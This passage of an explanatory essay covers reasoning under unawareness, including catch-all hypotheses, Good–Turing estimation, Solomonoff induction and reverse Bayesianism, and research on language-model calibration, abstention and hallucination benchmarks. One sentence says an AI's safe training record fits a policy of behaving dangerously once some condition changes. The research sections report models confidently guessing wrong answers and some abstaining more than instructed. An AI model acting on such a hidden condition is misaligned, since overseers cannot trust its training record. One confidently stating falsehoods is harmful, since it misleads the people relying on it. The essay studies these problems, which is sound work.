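Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need a larger model when in use. It resembles an improvised form of pair prediction. They gave a model a text followed by one of its own guesses at the next word, then the same text without the guess. They expected the model to copy the guess if it lacked knowledge and to ignore it if many continuations were possible. A small model trained on artificial questions behaved this way. With real text, the method reached an AUROC of about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but it did little better than chance on Pythia, another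 family of open models.

The larger model is an imperfect substitute for the truth. If neither model has learned a date, both are uncertain and the method labels their uncertainty aleatoric, even though the date is in an encyclopedia. The labels therefore identify gaps that the larger model has filled but misclassify those that both models share. As larger models improve, the two will share fewer gaps, but those that remain will be the hardest to find with this method.

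*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that language models' ordinary uncertainty measures do not separate ignorance from chance, even in combination. The paper adds a separate classifier that first estimates whether a question is ambiguous, so that the system can interpret the same uncertainty score differently for ambiguous and unambiguous questions. This improved error prediction on both kinds of question, and it helped even with models that had already been trained specifically on ambiguity.

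## Can a reasoner allow for possibilities it has never considered?

If a program for diagnosing a car that won't start has no hypothesis about a potato in the tailpipe, it assigns all its probability to the starter motor once tests have ruled out the fuel and the battery. Bayesian updating can produce the same false certainty even when the evidence rules out no hypothesis and only favours one wrong hypothesis over another.

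Take a reasoner that allows for two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 30% of the time and one that is fair, and gives each a probability of 1/2. The actual coin lands heads 90% of the time, and 100 tosses give 90 heads. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other:

$$\frac{P(0.5\mid\text{data})}{P(0.3\mid\text{data})}=\frac{1/2}{1/2}\times\left(\frac{0.5}{0.3}\right)^{90}\left(\frac{0.5}{0.7}\right)^{10}\approx 3\times10^{18}$$

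The reasoner is now practically certain that the coin is fair, even though a fair coin gives 90 or more heads in 100 tosses only about once in 65 quadrillion attempts. The likelihood ratio compares the two hypotheses only with each other, so it does not reflect how improbable this result is for a fair coin. More tosses make the problem worse, because the odds in favour of the fair coin typically grow by a factor of about 1.5 per toss while the reasoner still gives heads a probability of 50%.

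*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states the theorem that usually reassures Bayesians: if the truth is among the hypotheses and has a positive prior probability, the reasoner's forecasts converge on the true probabilities. Even a tiny prior can be enough. The same 100 tosses favour a heads rate of 0.9 over a fair coin by about $10^{16}$ to one, so a prior of one in a million would have sufficed. But a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, because updating only multiplies the probability it already has.

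### A hypothesis for "something else"

An obvious fix is to give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". This works quite well for the car. If the program reserves 10% for the catch-all and scales the other causes down to 36%, 31.5% and 22.5%, ruling out the fuel and the battery leaves 69% on the starter motor and 31% on the catch-all. The calculation assumes that the car has only one fault, so a car with some other fault is sure to pass both tests.

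The coin is harder, because the reasoner needs the probability of 90 heads given the catch-all hypothesis, "something else". One way to express complete ignorance is to treat every sequence of tosses as equally likely. The fair-coin hypothesis does the same, so no result could make the catch-all more probable relative to it. Another way is to treat every heads rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then the result favors the catch-all over the fair coin by about $7\times10^{14}$ to one. But this version is a definite hypothesis, that the coin has some fixed heads rate, and it leaves out coins whose tosses depend on earlier ones.

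Philosophers have argued about catch-all hypotheses since Abner Shimony discussed them in 1970. Most of the objections de Canson collects in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* concern the prior, because nobody has a principled way to choose a probability for a proposition with no content. Shimony responded by applying probabilities only among the hypotheses considered in a particular investigation. Others have suggested giving the catch-all an indefinite probability, or none.

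In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all makes sense to the person who is supposed to hold it. "None of the above" means every possibility except those listed, and someone who cannot articulate some possibilities has no obvious access to the full set. Steele and Stefánsson concede that abstractness comes in degrees and that people can have opinions about vague propositions, but they reject the claim that rationality requires everyone to hold a catch-all.

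De Canson defends the catch-all. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. On her view, learning about short stories lets this person divide up a region of possibilities that was there all along, rather than adding new ones. That may well be the right account of the catch-all, but evidence still cannot change its probability by a definite amount until somebody specifies how probable that evidence would be if the catch-all were true.

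### Counting what has turned up once

A reasoner can sometimes use data to estimate the probability of encountering something it has never seen. Suppose a biologist has caught 1,000 insects, and 120 of them belong to species that appear only once in the catch. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next insect belongs to a species not yet caught at about 120/1,000, or 12%.

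To see why, remove one insect at random and imagine catching it last. It would have been new exactly if its species appears once in the full catch, which is true of 120 of the 1,000. In symbols, let species $i$ have probability $p_i$, and let $N_1$ be the number of species seen exactly once in $n$ draws. Then

$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the expected chance that a draw yields a new species after $n-1$ earlier draws. Estimating it doesn't require knowing how many species exist or how common they are.

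The derivation assumes that each draw is independent and comes from the same unchanging source, so the guarantee no longer holds if a biologist moves to another river. The observer must also be able to recognise a new kind. A classifier that assigns every leaf to one of 54 insect groups would never count a new one. The estimate also depends on the categories, since counting by species gives a higher figure than counting by family. The 12% is only the chance of finding something new and doesn't indicate what it will be. The same count later proved useful for facts that appear once in a language model's training text.

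If its assumptions hold, the estimate answers the complaint that a catch-all has no principled probability. Steele and Stefánsson mention a related proposal by the statistician Sandy Zabell, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses abstract enough to cover any new species. But the question must already be about repeated draws, and it is hard to see what a physicist in 1890 should have counted to find the probability of relativity.

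### A prior over every program

A more ambitious repair is to leave nothing out. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that combines every computer program that can make predictions and gives shorter programs more weight. If program $i$ is $\ell_i$ bits long and gives the data $x$ a probability $\nu_i(x)$, the mixture is

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i}\,\nu_i(x).$$

The sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so the mixture's total loss ($-\log_2$ of the probability it gave the data) exceeds that of program $i$ by at most $\ell_i$ bits, however long the data run. If a program that predicts 90% heads takes 30 bits, the mixture never falls more than 30 bits behind it. The reasoner that settled on a fair coin is 53 bits behind that program after 100 tosses and falls about half a bit further behind with each additional toss.

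However, no computer can run this predictor. Sterkenburg gives a short version of Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument that no program can learn every pattern that programs can generate. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence of zeros and ones by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. A program can follow this recipe, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it.

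Solomonoff's predictor escapes Putnam's argument only because it is not computable. A program can produce a series of approximations that converges on its predictions, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. To make a forecast, someone has to stop the series. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the result is an ordinary program, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

Approximations also take a lot of computation. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes one that runs all programs in parallel and gives each $n$-bit program prefix a share $2^{-n}$ of the computing time. A 30-bit program would get about a billionth of it. A hypothesis can therefore be in the prior and still not affect the current forecast. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (Ben_West, 2026) similarly models human unawareness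 as facts whose implications a person has not had time to work out, and argues that a reasoner can then estimate how much it is missing. That seems plausible for consequences that more thought would reveal, but less so for causes the reasoner has no information about.

Which programs count as short depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but Sterkenburg points out that for any particular sequence, the choice of languages can make the difference as large as one likes. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this and measure length relative to everything the predictor can look up, including existing software and data. They prove that a rival can then do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the predictor could not look up, such as next year's sports results. This limits how far accessible rivals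 can outperform the predictor, but it does not guarantee that the predictor's forecasts are accurate.

### What an ideal predictor must leave open

Ebtekar and colleagues use a small puzzle to show why accuracy is unattainable. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would say it returns 0 for 0, but for each of the 19 possible answers, exactly $19^{15}$ functions fit the observations. Preferring the rule "return the same number" requires a bias that the data did not supply. Experience with earlier puzzles cannot supply it either, because generalising from them to the next puzzle is the same kind of problem.

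If an AI system has given only safe responses in training, its record fits the rule "be safe", but it also fits "be safe while some condition holds, and dangerous otherwise", for any condition that held throughout training. Because this uncertainty is unavoidable, some cautious agents are designed to act on the worst cases among their hypotheses.

How much a reasoner should doubt a pattern that has never failed depends on whether it treats the present as a continuation of the past or as a new episode. After a run of zeros, an ideal predictor scored on the entire sequence gives the next digit a probability of being 1 that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. A predictor that starts afresh, with the run available only as reference material, keeps that probability above a fixed minimum, however long the run was. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that the two are compared with different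 alternatives. Over the whole sequence, no simple rule could have specified when to switch to 1, but a predictor scored only from now on is compared with the simple rule "start with 1".

An ideal predictor can keep doubting a simple rule that always holds. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes a sequence constructed by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane in which every second digit copies the one before it. They chose the other digits to disrupt the predictor, based on its own forecasts. At infinitely many of the copied positions, Solomonoff's predictor gives the right digit a probability that is below 1 by at least a fixed margin. The 2026 paper proves that a different ideal predictor, which uses a reflective oracle, does converge in such cases. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that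 consult the device.

All these bounds rely on a logarithmic loss, which lets an uncertain predictor hedge. Ebtekar and colleagues show that hedging is essential. If the predictor has to name a single digit each time, some sequence makes it wrong at every step, even though one of the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time.

### Sets of probabilities

Perhaps a reasoner shouldn't have to give a single probability at all. Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when there is no basis for putting a number on a risk. They often represent it with a set of probability distributions. Someone whose set gives heads anything from 30% to 70% can reasonably refuse both an even bet on heads and an even bet on tails, because each bet has an expected loss under some distribution in the set. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes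 a model by the economist Asen Kochov in which a person who knows that their picture of the world may be incomplete ends up with such a set.

In the coin example, the set of priors helps only if it covers hypotheses beyond those listed. Suppose the prior probability of the fair coin ranges from 1% to 99%, with the rest on the 30% coin. After 90 heads in 100 tosses, every member of the set gives the fair coin more than 99.9999%, so the range has narrowed to almost nothing around the wrong answer.

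Adding a catch-all with an unknown likelihood has the opposite effect. If "something else" may give the observed tosses any probability from 0 to 1, then its updated probability can lie anywhere from 0 to almost 1, and so can the forecast for the next toss. This range reflects the reasoner's ignorance, but it is too wide to guide action. A useful set must lie between these extremes, and setting its limits again requires assumptions about possibilities that nobody has described.

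### When every hypothesis predicted badly

The reasoner with two coins could have noticed that something was wrong without knowing what, because 90 heads in 100 tosses was very improbable under both of its hypotheses. Bayesian updating discards this information when it rescales the probabilities of the hypotheses to add up to one. To keep it, the reasoner can separately calculate how often each hypothesis would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and distrust the entire list if such a result would be very rare under all of them.

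The check needs a definition of "extreme". Under a fair coin, every sequence of 100 tosses is equally improbable, so the improbability of the exact sequence can't show whether the coin is fair. The number of heads works here, but it would miss a coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails, which gives an ordinary 50 heads. Counting the switches between heads and tails would expose that coin, because it switches 99 times where a fair coin switches about 50 times. Someone therefore has to guess in advance what kind of failure to look for, and a reasoner that tries many summaries of the data will sometimes raise a false alarm. Of the five repairs, this one would most easily have saved the reasoner in the example, although it does not provide the missing hypothesis.

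A reasoner who discovers that her beliefs were wrong does not necessarily become more modest. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who learns which actions have which effects and replaces her beliefs when an observation contradicts them. After each replacement, she acts as if the truth were certainly among her current models, no matter how often that has been false before. The paper then adds an agent who suspects that her list of models is incomplete but cannot say what is missing. Steele and Stefánsson mention a proposal by Simon Grant and John Quiggin to quantify such a suspicion by basing the catch-all's probability on the agent's past experience of overlooking things. This resembles Good–Turing estimation applied to one's own surprises, and it too relies on surprises being about as frequent in the future as in the past.

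### Keeping the old ratios

Pettigrew observes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence, but no satisfactory account of how to respond when you become aware of a new possibility. The economists Karni and Vierø offer a rule for this case.

In one model, a person's possibilities come from two lists, the available acts and their conceivable consequences. A state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two consequences give $2^2=4$ states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to $3^2=9$. Columbus made this kind of discovery, since he could consider drowning, turning back or reaching India, but not finding a new continent. Discovering a third act instead gives $2^3=8$ states and splits each old one in two. The first nuclear chain reaction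 was a discovery of this second kind, because it gave people a new way to produce electricity and explosions, which were already familiar consequences.

Karni and Vierø assume that the person maximises expected utility before and after the discovery and that attitudes to plain lotteries do not change. When the discovery is a new consequence, they also assume that choices between acts that differ only in the old states stay the same. It follows that for any two old states $s$ and $s'$ with positive probability,

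$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(s')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(s')}.$$

They call this reverse Bayesianism, because it adds possibilities and scales down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, whereas ordinary updating removes possibilities and scales up the rest. If a mechanic has 40% on the fuel, 35% on the battery and 25% on the starter motor, and then gives the potato 10%, the first three should fall to 36%, 31.5% and 22.5%. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the result to discoveries that also rule out some old possibilities.

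The theory does not explain why the potato should get 10%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism does not explain where priors come from either. That is fair, but for the reasoner with two coins, the probability given to the new hypothesis is the only number that matters. If the reasoner thinks of the 90% coin after the 100 tosses, reverse Bayesianism correctly keeps the odds between the other two hypotheses at $3\times10^{18}$ to one. To learn that both are almost certainly false, the reasoner has to check how well the new hypothesis would have predicted the tosses.

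### When a new possibility bears on the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, your partner has told you she will be working late, but you see her enter your best friend's house and conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which you had not considered. This new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to their being just warm friends. Similarly, once physicists knew of special relativity, they had reason to change their relative confidence in older claims about whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion.

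The same can happen when a discovery only divides existing possibilities more finely. You are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy when it occurs to you that its language might be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language. You associate easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism could split the change into two steps: first awareness grows and the ratios stay the same, then ordinary learning changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens at the second step to prompt learning. Another defence is that "they are having an affair" expresses a different proposition once you know about the party, so the rule never applied to it. They consider this ad hoc, and it would leave the rule applying to few cases. They conclude that reverse Bayesianism holds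 when the new possibility is not evidence for one old possibility over another.

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, shows that this restriction fails too if one spells it out in the way Steele and Stefánsson did in earlier work. You know that a ten-pence coin is fair, and you believe that every such coin has a lion on the tails side. Then you discover that some have Stonehenge instead. Heads and "tails with a lion" both exclude Stonehenge, so the restricted rule counts the discovery as irrelevant between them and keeps them equal. If you give Stonehenge 20%, the results are as follows:

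| | Before | Old ratio kept | Sensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Tails with a lion | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Tails with Stonehenge | not considered | 20% | 20% |

The rule gives a fair coin only a 40% chance of landing heads. Yet in another of Mahtani's cases, with exactly the same formal structure, keeping the ratio is sensible. You hear singing in the shower of a flat and think it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant you know of. When you realise that there may be a second tenant, you can reasonably lower both probabilities equally to make room for that possibility. The cases differ because you know that the coin is fair, which fixes the total probability of tails, whereas nothing fixes the total probability that the singer is a tenant. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos, 2024) concludes that a theory must describe how the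 possibilities change before it can specify how to spread belief over them.

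## Do present language models know what they know?

A large language model usually lacks particular facts, such as a date, an author or a dosage. A missing fact is a known unknown if the model's confidence falls when it is asked for that fact. Researchers have four ways to measure this confidence, which can give very different figures for the same answer.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

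The most direct reading is the probability that the model gave to the words it wrote. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities penalises long answers, so Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, take the $n$-th root of the product for an answer of $n$ tokens:

$$c=\hat p(\mathbf{s}\mid\mathbf{x})^{1/n}$$

An answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.9 now gets 90%, whatever its length. However, the formula counts every token equally. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence about when a bridge opened, with a probability of 99% on nine of the tokens and 30% on the year. The formula gives the sentence 88%, even though the user needed only the year. This method also requires the token probabilities, which some companies do not provide.

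A user can ask any chatbot how sure it is. But the model produces "90%" in the same way as it produces any other words, and learning to predict the next token teaches it what people tend to write in such places, not how often its own answers are right. Another method uses a second model to convert hedging words in the reply, such as "probably" and "might", into a probability. The result then also depends on how well the second model interprets those words.

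The third reading comes from asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and checking whether the answers agree. Simply comparing the strings would count "1931" and "It opened in 1931" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy avoids this by first grouping the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model can judge. The entropy formula then applies to the groups. Suppose that out of ten answers about the bridge, seven mean 1931, two mean 1913 and one means 1928. With natural logarithms, which give a result in units called nats,

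$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80.$$

Ten different years would give an entropy of 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers. Ten identical answers give zero, even if all ten are wrong. The method therefore detects errors that vary between attempts but misses those that the model repeats. Abbasli and colleagues make the related point that methods based on repeated sampling give overconfident estimates when the model's own predictions are poorly calibrated. Repeated sampling also multiplies the computation required, and the resulting entropy describes the question rather than any one answer. For example, 1931 and 1928 both get an entropy of 0.80, although the model gave one seven times as often as the other.

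The last way to measure a model's confidence uses signals inside the network. A researcher records the network's internal values while it answers questions with known answers, then fits a linear probe that predicts from those values whether each answer is right. This takes a single pass and can find information that does not appear in the output. However, it requires labelled examples and access to the network's internal values, and a probe fitted to one kind of question may work less well on another.

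### Evidence from 2022 to 2024

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. This also worked fairly well, and larger models did it better. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

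A different test is whether models recognise questions that nobody can answer. Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, collected 6,884 questions, half of them with no definite answer, such as "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" They classed a reply as uncertain if it resembled any of a list of phrases expressing doubt. With the threshold for resemblance set to make the two error rates equal, GPT-4 misclassified 25% of each kind of question. Before additional training, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model misclassified 49%, hardly better than chance. These results are weak evidence of whether a model can assess its own memory, since the wording of a question about the stock market in ten years is enough to show that nobody knows the answer.

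In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford tested semantic entropy on questions with definite answers. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the answers' exact wording. They designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the model answers again. They did not claim that it catches errors a model has learned from false text.

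### Eighty models compared

Tao and colleagues tested 80 models, from 0.6 billion to 671 billion parameters, on difficult multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law. They used one prompt to have each model reason briefly, answer, state a numerical uncertainty and express its doubt in words. They then compared three measures of uncertainty: token probability, the stated number, and another model's interpretation of the hedging words. They left out repeated sampling because it takes a lot of computation, and internal signals because most users have no access to them.

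Hedging words performed best on both calibration and discrimination, about 10% ahead of the second-best method. This is surprising for the least precise of the three methods, and part of the result may come from the judge. Tao and colleagues noticed that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any expression of doubt, and that the judge tended to score such replies as highly uncertain. Many of these replies were wrong, so the scores improved the method's results even though they reflected a failure to follow instructions. The researchers also tested the judge's reliability only in a small experiment. The ranking is therefore good evidence that hedges contain usable information, but weaker evidence that they are more informative than the other two measures.

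Other findings do not depend on the judge. Larger models generally gave better confidence estimates, but the gains levelled off. Within Qwen3, a family of open models, versions trained further after the next-token stage did better on all three readings than versions without that training. Models that reason at length before answering were better calibrated, and in the cases the researchers examined closely, reasoning cut the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%.

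Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of a model's confidence. The largest Qwen3 model got only 67% of the questions right, about 15 percentage points fewer than GPT-4.1, yet its confidence was among the best however the researchers read it. When they read confidence from hedges, a model's calibration was also almost unrelated to its discrimination.

Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, was more than 10% better in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Tao and colleagues suggest that the structure of reasoning problems helps. A model can run into a contradiction while working through a calculation, but it has no intermediate steps to check when it misremembers a date.

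### A default of declining to answer

In 2025 Anthropic researchers looked inside a model for what makes it say "I don't know". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how they traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a substitute network from units called features, each of which responds to a recognisable concept, and followed how the features strengthen or suppress one another.

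Researchers found a group of "can't answer" features in a language model that are active by default when a user asks a question. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress this group. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppresses the "can't answer" features and the model answers "basketball". When it is asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, those features stay active and it declines. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, the model made up an answer, chess.

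The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers attribute this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model could not recall his papers. The mechanism responds to whether the model has encountered the subject before, which only roughly indicates whether it has learned the fact in question. It should work well for people the model has never encountered and badly for people it knows a little about. The researchers traced selected prompts in a single model, so their results do not establish how many wrong answers arise this way or whether current models work similarly.

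### Does confidence change what a model does?

A researcher may be able to read low confidence from a model that goes on to answer anyway. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models act on their confidence. They used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, all from 2024 or 2025, and asked for an immediate answer without written reasoning. The experiment had four phases:

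1. The model answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. The researchers recorded the probability of the option it chose. Separately, they showed the model its answer and had it rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The model got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers changed Gemma's internal activity to raise or lower its confidence, and counted how often it abstained.
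4. They told each model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%.

GPT-4o's raw probabilities were much too high. To correct them, the researchers divided the model's scores by a constant before applying the softmax. The constant that worked best on a separate set of questions was 4.1. For example, if the scores are 3, 1 and 0, dividing by 4.1 lowers the top option's probability from 84% to 48%. After this correction, the ECE was 0.046. The AUROC was 0.90 with or without the correction, which doesn't change the order of the answers.

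In the first phase, when GPT-4o could not abstain, it got 63.7% of the questions right. Once it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain. It was about 12 percentage points less likely to abstain for every ten percentage points of added confidence, and equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence cut the odds of abstaining by a factor of about 2.7. This effect was roughly ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search of Wikipedia turned up relevant text.

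GPT-4o nevertheless made poor use of its confidence. Its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1% when it chose which questions to answer. If the AUROC of 0.90 held for these questions too, the model would have scored above 80% by answering the same number of questions but choosing those where its confidence was highest. The many abstentions were partly due to the instructions, which falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option. But that warning does not explain why the model failed to abstain on so many of the questions it got wrong.

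In the third phase, the researchers took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence. They subtracted the model's average internal activity on the low-confidence questions from its average on the high-confidence ones, which gave them a direction that distinguishes high from low confidence. They then added positive or negative multiples of this direction to the model's activity while it processed 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these without this change, 66.5% at the strongest setting towards low confidence, and 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence.

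Using a statistical breakdown, Kumaran and colleagues attributed 67% of this effect to a shift of probability between the real options and the option to abstain, and 26% to a change in how the model turned a given level of confidence into a decision. The first figure calls for some caution because they defined confidence in this phase as the gap between the probability of the best real option and that of abstaining. The direction they found may therefore partly encode a tendency to abstain rather than doubt about the answer, and adding it would then change abstention almost by construction. They chose this definition deliberately, to capture confidence as the model uses it when it can abstain.

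The experiment gives good evidence that Gemma's abstentions depend on an internal signal, but that signal was only weakly related to whether its answers were correct. Steering from low to high confidence raised the share of questions that Gemma answered from 33.5% to 93%, while accuracy among those answers fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. This implies that the additional answers were right about 51% of the time, so when steered toward low confidence, the model withheld answers that were nearly as accurate as those it gave. Gemma's token probabilities also predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.62, and linear probes of the internal activity just before the answer did no better, at 0.59.

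In the fourth phase, GPT-4o's confidence and the instructed threshold had about equally strong effects on abstention, with standardised sizes of 1.09 and 1.03. The model was far more cautious than its instructions required: when its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The same instructions had almost no effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had to generate 20 rewordings and pick the one that worked best. A developer who writes "answer only if you are 70% sure" into a prompt therefore cannot assume the model will apply that threshold or any other.

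All four models' ratings of their own answers were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But adding the ratings to the token probabilities improved predictions of when a model would abstain. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, probes of internal activity before the answer accounted for 58% of the variation in token probabilities and 39% of the variation in the ratings, and each measure captured something the other missed. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both partly reflect a richer internal state.

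Token probabilities did much better here than in the comparison of 80 models, probably because each answer was a single digit. In the larger comparison, probabilities were averaged over a whole response, including its reasoning, which diluted the probability of the token that decided the answer. It is therefore hard to tell how much a ranking of the four readings depends on the form of the answers.

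### How often leading models guess

Newer models have taken a simpler, much larger test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, asked models 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. According to the company's launch announcement (Artificial Analysis, 2025), all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, so scores from before and after the revision are not comparable (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

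The test's best-known figure is the "hallucination rate". As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it,

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer, so the denominator contains only the questions it did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although it answered only 10% of all the questions incorrectly.

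In October and November 2026, the rates of leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

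| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

Highly accurate models can still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy and the highest rate in the table.

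The tendency to guess can also change while knowledge stays almost the same. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on the older version of the test, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy.

A high rate is a clear warning to anyone who relies on a model for facts, but a low rate is harder to interpret because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Before the October revision, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' table, at 1%. LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, came third on the revised test with 8%.

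A low hallucination rate also does not establish that a model abstains on the right questions. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 90 of them at random. Of the ten it answers, it gets six right and four wrong. Its hallucination rate is 4/94, or about 4%, which is as low as any in the table, even though its choice of when to answer is unrelated to what it knows. The rate does not reflect the 54 right answers the model withheld, but its accuracy of 6% does, so the two figures should be read together. Gemini 4 Carbon led the test overall in late October, so indiscriminate refusal cannot explain its low rate.

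Even together, the two figures do not measure calibration, because the test records only whether an answer was right, partly right, wrong or missing, without a probability. A model that answers every question and attaches an accurate 30% to its guesses would have a worse hallucination rate than one that declines whenever it is less than certain, but its users would learn more. Comparing models that know different amounts also requires care. A model with 80% accuracy and a 60% hallucination rate gives 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, and so does one with 40% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate.

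### Chatbots on public questions

For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions were the kind that citizens might ask, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers scored the answers by hand on five criteria. One was transparency, which included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limitations. Another was timeliness, which included whether it recognised that its information might be out of date.

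Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots gave out-of-date answers without detecting that the rules or numbers had changed. Several gave one nation's rule as if it applied across the UK, when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. There were also a few clear inconsistencies. With only 22 questions, the test is too small to estimate error rates, and it did not measure calibration in the statistical sense.

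Full Fact's daily repetition worked like a slow version of the agreement test, exposing changes from day to day that someone who asks once cannot see. Outdated rules and missing caveats are harder to catch this way. If a rule changed after a model's training and the model has not looked it up, it may give the old rule every time, with a semantic entropy of zero.

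## Why do models answer when they do not know?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations, the field's word for plausible falsehoods, to two separate causes. The first is pretraining, the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Doing this well makes the model produce some false statements. The second is how people score models afterwards, which means that much of a model's later training gives it little reason to withhold those statements.

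### Producing valid statements and recognising them

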